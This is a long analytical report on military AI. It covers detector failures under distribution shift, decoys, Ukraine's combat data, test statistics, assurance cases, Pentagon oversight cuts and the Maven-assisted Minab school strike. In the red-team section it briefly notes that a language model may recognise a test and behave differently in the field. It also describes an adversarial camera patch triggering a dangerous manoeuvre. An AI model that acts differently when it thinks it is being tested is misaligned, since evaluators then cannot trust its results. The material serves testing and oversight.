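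This method cannot find errors the model makes with high confidence. If the model labels a launcher under a good camouflage net as a "shed" with a score of 0.97, the image will never reach an expert. Engineers therefore also send experts some images chosen at random. They need a separate random sample to measure the error rate, because the images the software picks are harder than average.

### New places and new sensors

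All these remedies help most when the images in use resemble those in training. In the ATRNet-STAR tests, a model pretrained on radar images recognised 96.4 percent of vehicles when training and test images came from the same mixture of scenes. When it was trained on 19,584 images taken on sand and bare soil and tested on 77,791 from a city, a factory and woodland, accuracy fell to 19.5 percent. In the woodland it was 2.7 percent, close to the 2.5 percent expected from guessing among 40 vehicle types. The smaller training set explains little of the drop, because the same model got 85.2 percent right when trained on 18,071 images of 50 types from mixed scenes.

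Accuracy depends heavily on how the test images differ from the training images. Liu and colleagues measured 89.2 percent on a radar frequency band that the model had not seen in training, but 26.4 percent when the vehicles faced in new directions. Inkawhich's best model has since reached 47.6 percent in the new scenes, against 99.4 percent in familiar ones. Its pretraining data included unlabelled images from the same dataset, some of them from the test set, so accuracy would probably be lower in a completely new place.

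A few labelled images from the new place can recover much of the loss. In *SED-FOD*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a vehicle detector on 247 images from one radar over a university campus and tested it on 70 images from another radar at an air force base. Average precision, which falls with both misses and false alarms, was 22 percent. It rose to 47 percent after the detector learned from one labelled image from the second radar, and to 74 percent after ten. With a simpler method, however, one new image made the detector slightly worse. The test is also small, and Yang and colleagues' own method scored higher with eight new images than with ten, so differences of a few points mean little.

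Other attempts at adaptation have made models perform worse. *ShadowTransfer* (Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri, 2026) trained models to outline shadows in overhead images of three US cities, using 4,500 outlines that people had checked. Leaving the test city out of the training data lowered scores by 3.5 to 7.8 points on a measure of overlap, and a significant gap remained when the training set grew from 225 to 900 images. The drop was larger with six of the eight adaptation methods than with plain training. An army that plans to adapt its models in a new theatre should therefore test the adaptation method too.

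Even a change of camera can reduce a drone detector's performance. Lenhard and colleagues used recordings of the same drone flights from two thermal cameras. On the second camera's images, a detector trained on that camera scored 0.69, while one trained on the first scored 0.46. On the first camera's images, the detector trained on the second did almost as well as the one trained on the first. Scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.76 across seven detectors trained on the same data, but from 0.13 to 0.75 when the same detector was trained on five different datasets. A buyer can therefore learn more by asking a vendor about the training data than about the type of model.

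### Decoys and camouflage

Distribution shift in war is often deliberate, because an enemy who notices which vehicles escape attack can copy whatever protected them. Weather also changes images, but not in ways chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses.

The drone classifier from the earlier example correctly flagged 95 military vehicles and wrongly flagged 198 other objects. If the enemy adds 200 inflatable tanks and the classifier flags 90 percent of them, it produces 180 more false alarms, and its precision falls from 32 to 20 percent. Camouflage nets lower the detection rate instead, and if they halve it, the classifier finds about 48 of the 100 vehicles.

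Engineers can collect images of the decoys and train the model to recognise them as a separate class. This works only if the images show some difference between the decoys and real vehicles. If they don't, more images from the same camera will not help, and the army needs another sensor, such as one that detects engine heat. The enemy can counter a heat sensor by putting heaters in the decoys.

Some of the conditions that protect a target from detection also occur naturally. One detector that Lenhard and colleagues tested missed 65 percent of drones when their temperature was close to that of the background, and 38 percent otherwise. It missed 12 percent of drones over water and 68 percent against urban areas. These differences partly reflect other factors, such as how small the drones appeared, but a pilot who knew the figures would still have reason to approach over urban areas.

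### Models that abstain

The program labels every image, however strange, because one class average is always nearest. In the earlier example, an image at (30, 40) is about 43 away from the launchers' average, while the labelled launchers are all within 1.5 of that average. The program still labels the image a launcher because the trucks' average is slightly further away. Engineers can set a maximum distance beyond which the program passes the image to a person instead of labelling it. Other methods withhold a label when the model's highest confidence score is low or when several models give different labels.

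*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on the subject, describes the usual test, which mixes familiar and unfamiliar images and measures how well the method ranks them. A method that ranks them well can still create a lot of work for its users. Suppose 20 of 10,000 objects are of a new type, and the method abstains on 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the familiar ones. People then have to check 517 objects to find 18 new ones, and a busy unit may switch the method off.

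A model can also be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar-looking one, such as a good decoy. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested how the detection of unfamiliar input relates to accuracy, using simulated and real radar images at US Navy and Air Force laboratories. They found that a method's success at detecting such input cannot be used as a measure of the model's accuracy. A commander who hears that a system can recognize unfamiliar images should therefore still ask for its error rate on the images it does classify.

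A fixed confidence threshold can fail completely on new data. One of Lenhard and colleagues' detectors reported only objects it scored at 0.25 or higher. On images from its own dataset, 3 percent of its reports were false. On a dataset that another camera recorded in false colours, 98 percent were false, and it missed 99.9 percent of the drones. A detector with different training data missed practically every drone in the same images and raised virtually no false alarms, so the sky would have looked empty to its operator. Abstaining on individual objects cannot help in that case, because the detector reports almost no objects. Engineers need a separate check that compares the whole image with the training data and warns the operator that the detector may be missing objects.

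### Ukraine's combat data

Ukraine is the main exception to the shortage. Antoniuk reports that thousands of cameras and infrared sensors along the front supply its Avengers Labs platform with images of tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said that Ukraine had millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. The number of flights is more impressive than the number of images. If the platform's 5 million frames came evenly from 20,000 flights, a within-flight correlation of 0.5 would make them worth about 40,000 independent examples, a thousand times as many as the unit with 20 flights has. Ukraine also keeps adding new images, so the collection can keep up with changes the enemy makes.

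Companies get access to Ukrainian battlefield data through closed systems. Brave1, a state body for defence technology, set up the Dataroom with Palantir for vetted Ukrainian developers, initially for detecting and intercepting enemy drones, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Brave1 спільно з Palantir запускають платформу Dataroom*. According to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software*, more than 100 companies had access by 11 June 2026, but the public announcements do not specify data rights or commercial terms. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* that up to 12 British defence firms may train models in Avengers Labs.

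The closed systems protect military secrets and Ukraine's bargaining position. Fedorov called the data one of the country's "cards" in negotiations, according to The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*. But the closed systems also make it harder for foreign engineers, who cannot browse the images, to notice problems such as nearly all the examples of one launcher coming from a single month.

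The data should be excellent for predicting how a model will perform in Ukraine next month, but less useful for predicting how it will perform in another war, because all the flights share one enemy, one landscape and one style of fighting. If this gives any two of the 40,000 examples a correlation of just 0.01, then by the same formula they are equivalent to only about 100 independent examples for predicting performance in other wars.

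Some of the equipment will reappear elsewhere. The Straits Times reports that in March 2026 Ukraine sent anti-drone specialists to four Middle Eastern countries that wanted help against Iran's Shahed drones. Models that learned to detect Shaheds over Ukraine would be a good starting point there, but the background would be desert, and Liu and colleagues' results show how much worse detection can get against a new background. For a naval war in the Pacific, images of tanks and trenches would be useful mainly for pretraining.

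Civilians may be the largest gap in the training data. Antoniuk lists only military categories, and many civilians have left the areas near the front. Liiv and colleagues chose backgrounds with few people for their synthetic images because they expected few civilians in a war zone. A model for fighting in an inhabited city needs many examples of buses, delivery vans and people carrying tools, since these would cause most of its false alarms.

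An ally could therefore build a first model from Ukraine's data and collect its own labelled images as soon as it knows where it may have to fight. The experiments with ten radar images and 100 thermal images suggest that even a small set of such images can help a lot if it comes from many flights and includes the civilian traffic.

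## Testing a system before and after it is fielded

An army that adapts a Ukrainian detection model to its own terrain still has to test whether the model works there. Testers run repeated trials, count the failures and estimate how often the system will fail in use. The number of trials limits what they can infer, and the choice of trials usually limits it further.

### What a run without failures shows

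Suppose a drone makes *n* test flights without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* per flight and the flights are independent, the probability of such a run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

After ten clean flights, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26 percent, so a drone that fails on one flight in four could still have passed. It takes 299 clean flights to show that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1 percent. For long runs the bound is close to 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of clean flights, so lowering it to a tenth takes about ten times as many flights.

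One failure raises the number of flights needed for the 1 percent claim from 299 to 473. Testers should plan for the extra flights, because even a good drone will probably fail at least once during the test. A drone with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 flights without a failure.

Tests of expensive weapons never approach these numbers. The US Navy fired its new anti-radar missile, the AARGM-ER, in three tests in fiscal year 2025, and one succeeded, according to FlightGlobal's *US Navy aviation programmes face persistent challenges, DOT&E reports*. The missile is not an AI system, but the same arithmetic applies to both. One success in three is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 1 and 91 percent. Engineers can still learn a lot from the recordings of a failed flight, which may show what broke.

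### Trials that differ from use

The formula assumes independent trials, but flights on the same day share their weather, crew and targets. If a team makes 300 flights in ten days, 30 a day, and the same-day correlation is 0.5, the effective-sample formula for drone frames counts them as about 19 independent flights. The upper bound then rises from 1 percent to roughly 15 percent.

Trials must also match the conditions in which the system will be used. Test flights over summer fields without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate over summer fields only. If a fifth of the missions later take place over snow, and the detector fails on 30 percent of those, the fleet will fail on at least 6 percent of its missions. This is distribution shift again, and more flights over summer fields would not reveal it. Testers can test conditions such as snow, dusk and towns separately, but ten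 conditions at 299 flights each take 2,990 flights. In peacetime they also have to guess which jammers and decoys an enemy will use.

Test images need to be new to the model. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, notes that a Pentagon manual on testing AI requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Testers can meet that requirement only if the contract lets them run their own tests.

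### What an update does to old evidence

The 299 flights are evidence only about the software version used in them. Adding a new map display probably doesn't affect the evidence about the detector, but if engineers retrain the detector, a cautious tester restarts the flight count from zero.

Replaying old recordings reduces the work of retesting a system after an update. Testers can run the old and new detectors on the same stored footage overnight and have experts review only the frames on which the two disagree. The method works badly for a controller, because its commands would have changed what the camera saw next. The stored footage also lacks the new decoy that prompted the update. If developers keep adjusting the model until it does well on the same footage, good results there no longer show that it will do well elsewhere, so testers should withhold some recordings from them.

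Hegseth's 30-day target for fielding new commercial models will be hard to meet. Courtney reports that permission to run software on the services' networks routinely takes three to six months or longer, and that the Army requires a separate assessment for each setting, from office clouds to disconnected field devices. If permission takes six months, a supplier that releases a model every month will have released several newer ones before the first is approved. Incremental certification, in which engineers re-examine only the arguments that a change affects, could shorten the wait, but Sofia and colleagues, who recommend it, don't expect a demonstration until 2027 to 2029.

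### Simulations, searches for failures and red teams

The US Army's test command has built digital models of its vehicle ranges, where it can run far more trials than on the real ranges and change the weather at will, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). A million simulated runs without a failure would put a very low upper limit on the failure rate in simulation. To find out how well that result applies to the real system, testers have to reproduce real trials in the simulator, including ones that went wrong, and compare the results. They can do this only for conditions in which they have real trials, and these can be hard to arrange. The AARGM-ER missile, for example, flies too far for most test sites, so a realistic live firing requires several ranges to work together.

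Random trials are a poor way to find rare faults. Suppose a detector fails only when low sun, a wet road and a steep camera angle coincide, which happens on one flight in 1,000. Testers would need 2,995 random flights for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once. An optimiser like those engineers use in design can vary these conditions in a simulator, always moving towards lower detection scores, and may find the combination in an afternoon. Because the optimiser selects conditions likely to cause failure, the share of its tests that fail does not measure the failure rate in use. Testers still need random trials to estimate that rate.

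A red team is a group of experts who attack the system as an enemy would. Without one, specialists can each approve their own part and miss a danger that arises from how the parts interact. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes security testers who look only for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanics. Neither group notices that an enemy could cause a dangerous manoeuvre by placing a specially designed patch in view of the robot's camera.

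Courtney found that neither the Pentagon's manual nor the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 makes red-team attacks a formal stage of testing, and wants them to be compulsory for every AI purchase. A red team that finds nothing provides only weak reassurance, because the result depends on the team's skill and how long it had. A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it than in the field, which makes its test results a less reliable guide to how it will behave in use.

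### Monitoring in use

Operational use provides the most realistic evidence of how a system performs, but some of its failures then happen on real missions. Kapusta and colleagues want operators to track the model's performance, the conditions it works in, signs that its input data are changing, and accidents. A detector's misses are harder to track than its false alarms, because analysts see every object it flags but learn of a tank it missed only if somebody finds it another way. To measure misses, analysts have to search a random sample of footage themselves. If one object in 100 is a military vehicle, they must look through about 10,000 objects to find 100 of them.

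The Pentagon's manual already tells programme managers to detect and respond to falling performance, but Courtney notes that the monthly reports under Hegseth's strategy cover new capabilities, not declining performance in systems already in service. He proposes automatic warnings when performance falls and, for the seven Pace-Setting Projects, quarterly joint test reviews. The warnings also need to go to someone with the authority to withdraw the model the same day.

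### An assurance case for a drone's detector

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. In the framework of Kapusta and colleagues, who work for the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, the top claim is always that the system, within its defined scope, will do what its users intend without unacceptable risk throughout its life.

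Developers first write down the scope, the smaller claims that together support the top claim, and the evidence reviewers will accept. They then test, repair and retest the system until the reviewers accept the case. Once it is in service, they reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone discovers a possible new risk. Under the framework, each programme chooses its own methods and acceptable error rates.

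A small case for the reconnaissance drone's detector could cover summer daylight, farmland and villages, the specified camera, and heights of 100 to 300 metres. An analyst checks every flag before anyone acts on it. The numbers in the table are invented, and each limit holds with about 95 percent confidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses fewer than 8% of military vehicles | It found 285 of 300, each on a separate flight | A retrained model, new vehicles or new camouflage |
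| It flags fewer than 3% of civilian objects | It flagged 60 of 3,000 from many places | A retrained model or a region with different traffic |
| Analysts accept fewer than 2% of its false alarms | They accepted 2 of 400 in an exercise | A new display, more drones per analyst or false alarms of a new kind |
| The software fails to warn of snow, dusk or a wrong camera less than 1% of the time | It gave a warning on all 299 test recordings | A retrained model or a new camera |
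| Simple deceptions do not defeat the detector | A red team tried nets, paint and decoys for two weeks, and developers fixed what it found | A retrained model or a new enemy trick |

The argument depends mostly on the claim about analysts. The detector in the earlier example of 10,000 objects would meet the first two claims and still raise 198 false alarms, of which up to four could get past the analysts. Reviewers should therefore ask how closely the exercise resembled a long night with many drones in the air, and what happens after a false alarm gets past the analysts.

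If engineers retrain the detector to recognise a new decoy, four of the five claims must be checked again. The fifth, about analysts, still holds only if the new model's false alarms are of the same kind as the old one's. Incremental certification therefore saves little work here.

An assurance case can also be misleading, because the people who write it usually want the system to pass and choose most of the evidence. The table makes gaps in that evidence easier to notice. If nobody tested in rain, for instance, a reviewer can see this and either demand such tests or exclude rain from the scope.

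### What mathematical proof can cover

Engineers can prove some properties of ordinary software instead of testing for them. In formal verification, they state a property precisely and construct a computer-checked mathematical proof that the program has it for every input the statement covers. This used to be very slow. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

Language models can now write some of these proofs. Such a proof might show that single-threaded programs built from a certain library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, which no number of trials could establish. It would not cover longer inputs, programs that run several threads at once, or wrong answers that cause no memory error.

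Engineers could prove that no radio message can corrupt the memory of a drone's flight computer, or that a simple backup controller never commands a climb above a set height. These proofs rest on assumptions, such as that the chip works as its manual describes. The proofs make updates easier to handle, because a computer can recheck them against the new code and show engineers at once which ones no longer hold.

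Proving that a learned detector recognises trucks would require a mathematical definition of which images show a truck. Nobody has such a definition, which is why engineers train detectors on examples. They can sometimes prove something narrower, for instance that no change in brightness up to a certain limit alters the label the detector gives one particular photograph. But that label may be wrong to begin with, and the proof does not cover changes caused by mud or a camouflage net. Engineers can also prove that the program running the detector never crashes, but this does not rule out the detector missing every truck in the snow.

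### The Pentagon's test office

The US armed services run most of their own tests. Developmental tests give engineers feedback on a design, and operational tests show whether the system works in realistic conditions. Since 1983 the independent office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, has overseen the operational tests and reported to Congress. All major programmes need its approval for their operational test plans.

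On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work not required by law and cut its civilian staff to 30. He expected this to save $300 million a year, and wrote that a review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Breaking Defense reports that the office previously had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, but the posts listed by unit in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89. By January 2026 the office's staff had recovered to 45.

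The Pentagon's testing office oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal year 2025, down from 265 in 2024. Cuts to the office do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes each, sometimes in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The reorganisation also abolished the emerging technologies unit, while new cyber and space units grew faster than most of the office, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

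The Pentagon's fastest-moving programmes receive the least oversight. In February 2026 the office covered only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier" pathway, which lets programmes skip many usual acquisition steps. Its staff fear that the services could use this pathway to avoid tests that the law would otherwise require.

Nobody has yet traced a failure in the field to the cuts. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reported that when Hegseth announced them, former officials expected worse second opinions but perhaps no effect on safety. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) published a letter in which she predicted that the cuts would lead to service members' deaths. GAO's evidence supports a higher risk but is not enough to show which prediction is right. A year is a short time for hidden faults to appear, and a smaller office is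 less likely to find them.

By August 2026 the office had taken its reports off its public website. Readers now need a Defense Department access card, although the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. The worry is reasonable for new reports, since combining them can reveal sensitive information, as it can with maintenance records. It is a weaker reason to remove old reports, which any interested government has had years to copy. Critics see the removal as part of a wider effort to avoid scrutiny. It deprives voters and outside engineers of one of the few independent accounts of how American weapons perform.

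### Testing earlier and sharing the results

In a December 2025 report, GAO examined whether Pentagon policy makes testing quick and useful. It compared the policies with four practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated rounds, use digital twins and keep asking users for feedback. The policies for urgent purchases and software reflected some of these practices, but those for major and middle-tier programmes, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not.

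Some of the delays GAO describes are easy to avoid. Air Force test officials said they had typically shared findings with programmes only after the final report was signed, so engineers lost time they could have spent on repairs. Testers also depend on the programmes they evaluate to fund their digital tools, and the rules do not guarantee them access to a contractor's digital twin. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

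Courtney adds a problem specific to AI, which is that each service decides for itself how large a sample, which statistical methods and which attacks an assurance case needs. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts failures in aircraft engines, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers don't even have to read the Air Force's case. Courtney accepts that different uses need different tests and objects only to the lack of a common standard of evidence. Congress has ordered a common framework for assessing models, but Courtney expects it only by June 2027, too late for the Pace-Setting Projects.

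Courtney proposes matching the effort to the risk. Office chatbots would get an automated check within 72 hours. Tools for intelligence analysis or maintenance that one service has already certified would get a 15-day review by the next service to adopt them, and weapons and targeting software would need a full assurance case. Sorting systems into these groups is difficult. The reconnaissance drone's detector would probably qualify for the 15-day review because it looks like an aid to analysts, but artillery may later fire at what it marks.

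### The cost of delay

Long testing can also kill people, because troops fight with an older system while a better one is being tested. A soldier might have to use a detector that misses one tank in five while a better model awaits approval. GAO itself notes that late programmes leave troops with older systems. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

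GAO argues that tests seldom cause delays. More often, a programme starts with an unrealistic plan, and testing reveals that the weapon does not yet work. Major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) cites immature technology as one reason why even the faster "middle tier" route is slow. Of 40 programmes that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with technology that was not ready.

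The Army's Dark Eagle hypersonic missile, which is not an AI system either, fits this account. It was due in September 2023, but launcher and production problems spoiled tests in 2023 and 2024. In January 2026 the Army still planned to field it that year, although the test office did not expect to have enough data to judge it until after March 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026). Skipping the remaining tests would get the missile to soldiers sooner, but their commanders would not know whether it was reliable.

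The case for speed is much stronger for software updates. The model already exists, and a three-to-six-month wait for permission may consist mostly of paperwork. Suppose the current detector misses 20 of the 100 military vehicles it encounters each month, and a new one would miss 5. There is a 10 percent chance that the new one has a hidden fault and would miss 60, and a month of testing would be certain to find the fault. Testing first loses an average of 13.5 detections, which is 90 percent of the 15 that a sound new model would have added that month. Fielding the model at once loses an average of 4 detections for every month that a fault goes unnoticed, which is 10 percent of the 40 extra misses. Testing for a month is therefore better if the fault would otherwise stay hidden for more than about 3.4 months.

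A unit with good monitoring might notice such a fault within weeks, and it should then install the update immediately, provided it can go back to the old version. Without monitoring, a fault that makes the detector miss vehicles could last all year. A department that wants to field AI faster therefore needs more people monitoring how it performs in use, but the Pentagon has cut the staff of the office that would check whether this monitoring is done.

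## AI in targeting, from sensor data to an approved strike

Military headquarters use what a deployed detector flags in targeting, the process of choosing what to attack, checking whether the attack is permitted, and assigning a weapon. US forces now do much of this work in the Maven Smart System (Maven), decision-support software that recommends and ranks options while a person formally decides.

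Intelligence staff list deliberate targets, such as naval bases, long before a war. Dynamic targets, such as a missile launcher leaving its shelter, appear during the fighting. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the US military's AI so far mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. An analyst has only minutes to tell a moving launcher from a crane and could mistake one for the other. An old target list may be out of date, for example if a building listed as a barracks has since become something else.

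### From a sensor to a strike

Suppose a drone films a long vehicle under trees near a village. Its video is one of more than 150 data inputs that Maven combines, according to Bloomberg's reporting in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Other inputs include satellite images, troop records and supply status, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. People decide where the drone flies, so their choices affect which places the software has no recent data on.

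A classifier marks the vehicle as a possible launcher, and an analyst accepts or rejects the mark. Public figures on Maven's accuracy at this step are old. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that the software recognised a tank about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in snow, compared with 84 percent overall for soldiers. Current models are presumably much better, but the Pentagon does not publish their error rates.

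The analyst has to establish whether the vehicle is a launcher and whose it is. Maven brings together radio intercepts, earlier sightings and written reports about the place. A language model can summarise the reports, as Anthropic's Claude did in Maven before the Defense Department stopped using the model. The summary will mislead the analyst if it leaves out the one report that describes the vehicle as a drilling rig.

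Staff then compare the location with a target database, which holds what analysts know about enemy sites, and a no-strike list of places such as hospitals, schools and mosques. Software can make this comparison in a second, but it won't flag a school that nobody has added to the list.

Maven can rank the weapon options for a target by factors such as the munitions available and the fuel needed to reach it. Planners also estimate how many civilians each option would kill. If a small bomb is deadly within 20 metres and a large one within 40, the large one covers four times the area. With one person per 250 square metres, it would endanger about 20 people instead of five. The density used depends on the records for the place. If they list a building as a barracks, the estimate of civilians inside will be zero for either bomb.

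Intelligence officers and lawyers review the file, and a commander with the necessary authority approves or rejects the strike. Maven passes the file between them within a single program. If the commander approves, an aircraft, gun or ship attacks the coordinates. The crew of a ship hundreds of kilometres away cannot see the target, so they cannot notice signs of civilians there, such as a playground.

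After a strike, analysts assess the damage, and image software can speed this up by comparing pictures from before and after. The pictures may show damage to a building but not who was inside, so a headquarters that has recorded the building as a barracks will count the strike as a success even if that record is wrong.

Additional reviews catch more mistakes only if the reviewers have different information. Three reviewers who each independently catch 80 percent of wrong targets together miss fewer than 1 percent. If all three look at the same outdated record, the second and third may catch nothing the first missed, and up to 20 percent get through.

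### Maven since 2017

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with software, because it had far more footage than its analysts could watch. Google, an early contractor, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which added maps, intelligence reports and strike-planning tools to the image recognition. A five-year contract in May 2024 was meant to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or field (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

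Use of Maven then grew quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. In March Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a formal programme, with its own place in the budget, by the end of September. Since 1 October every Marine Corps command has been able to get accounts, including on unclassified networks. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about 5,500 Marines used it in one month last summer. That figure is more informative than a total because it counts recent use.

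NATO and Ukraine also use Maven, and Poland bought it in November, according to Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026). Some of Poland's allies are looking for alternatives. Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026) reports that the Dutch army wants a European one by 2028, and that France and Germany agreed in July to examine building their own software. Poland is also developing two systems that might eventually replace Palantir's tools.

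In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Staff no longer have to copy coordinates between programs, which is a common source of errors. But a wrong record, or a wrong belief about what the software checks, can now affect far more people.

### The official figures on speed and staffing

Pentagon officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, says Maven helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

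More than 1,000 of these strikes came in the first 24 hours. The rounded figures imply about 1,000 targets on the first day, 330 a day over the next three and 320 a day over the remaining 34. The two-thirds drop after the first day fits better with staff having prepared a long target list before the war than with the software's speed determining the number of strikes. From then on, the supply of aircraft, missiles and worthwhile targets probably set the limit.

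Officials also say that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading that much would take 25,000 people working eight hours a day, so people can check a tiny sample of the results at most.

The best-known staffing figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition*, Emelia Probasco's 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could handle as many targets with about 20 people as a targeting cell from the Iraq war could with more than 2,000. The corps achieved this in exercises, and none of the official figures gives the number of wrong targets.

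### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE published in ABC Color, lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 school staff, nine parents and a clinic worker. According to Bloomberg, the strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century.

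The fullest account of the causes comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who described a series of small failures to Bloomberg. They spoke anonymously and did not share everything they knew.

The school stood on land that had been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and US records classified the site as a Guard facility. Commercial satellite images suggest that the school had its own walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database used for targeting. The classification did not change for almost seven more years.

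In late February 2026 the administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and the Guard's navy was a high-priority target for US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the Middle East. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with the other candidates, and the system listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven took several minutes to do much of the work that staff had spent hours on in earlier conflicts, preparing such lists and assessing how each target served the operation's aims.

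Some Centcom staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven, the officials said. These staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir has people with security clearances inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, so staff could have asked them what it checked. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has the main responsibility for the data, but said users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

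Palantir's statement and the officials' account can both be true. Software can work as specified and still contribute to a disaster if its users skip a check they think it performs. A contract that assigns responsibility for the data does not prevent this, because the analyst using the software has probably never read the contract.

### Whether people or software made the mistake

In March, Albergotti's sources, who were former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign, had blamed human error. They said the compound was a deliberate target from a list that Centcom had maintained for decades, and that analysts had missed the new walls and the public information about the school. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. People would also have reviewed the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally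 have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti concludes that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

This account is convincing about where the error began, because the record was wrong long before Maven reached its present form. It is weaker on why nobody caught the error in 2026, which Bloomberg's sources address. Those sources had also seen the results of an inquiry that had barely started when Albergotti wrote. But officials in a department under criticism may find it easier to blame a contractor's product than their colleagues, and people who built or used Maven may prefer to blame old-fashioned analysts.

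According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, The New York Times reported in June that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But commercial images already showed the playground in early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the staff's images were older than reported, or they were too coarse, or nobody looked closely, and each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

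More planning time might not have saved the school. A planner with three hours would have found the same classification in the same database, and the 2019 note would still have been in the other system. But the planner would have been more likely to look at a recent image or search for the address. Neither news reports nor Pentagon publications show how often planners made these checks before Maven.

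After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target for reasons to disqualify it. It has caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work, who did not say how many or how often it raises false alarms. Even a fairly crude check could be worthwhile. Suppose one of 1,000 targets is a school, and the software catches 90 percent of such errors but wrongly flags 2 percent of sound targets. Only about 4 percent of its flags would be correct, but staff would need to re-examine only about 21 targets for a 90 percent chance of finding the school, which is little work for that benefit. Requiring a recent image before any target goes forward would be another check, and it would not need AI.

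### The UN findings and the unpublished US report

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where another strike on the same day killed 22 people, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission found that the failure to verify the school's status "went beyond negligence". Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that the mission considered the school "the intended point of impact", which means the missiles did not stray from a military building next door.

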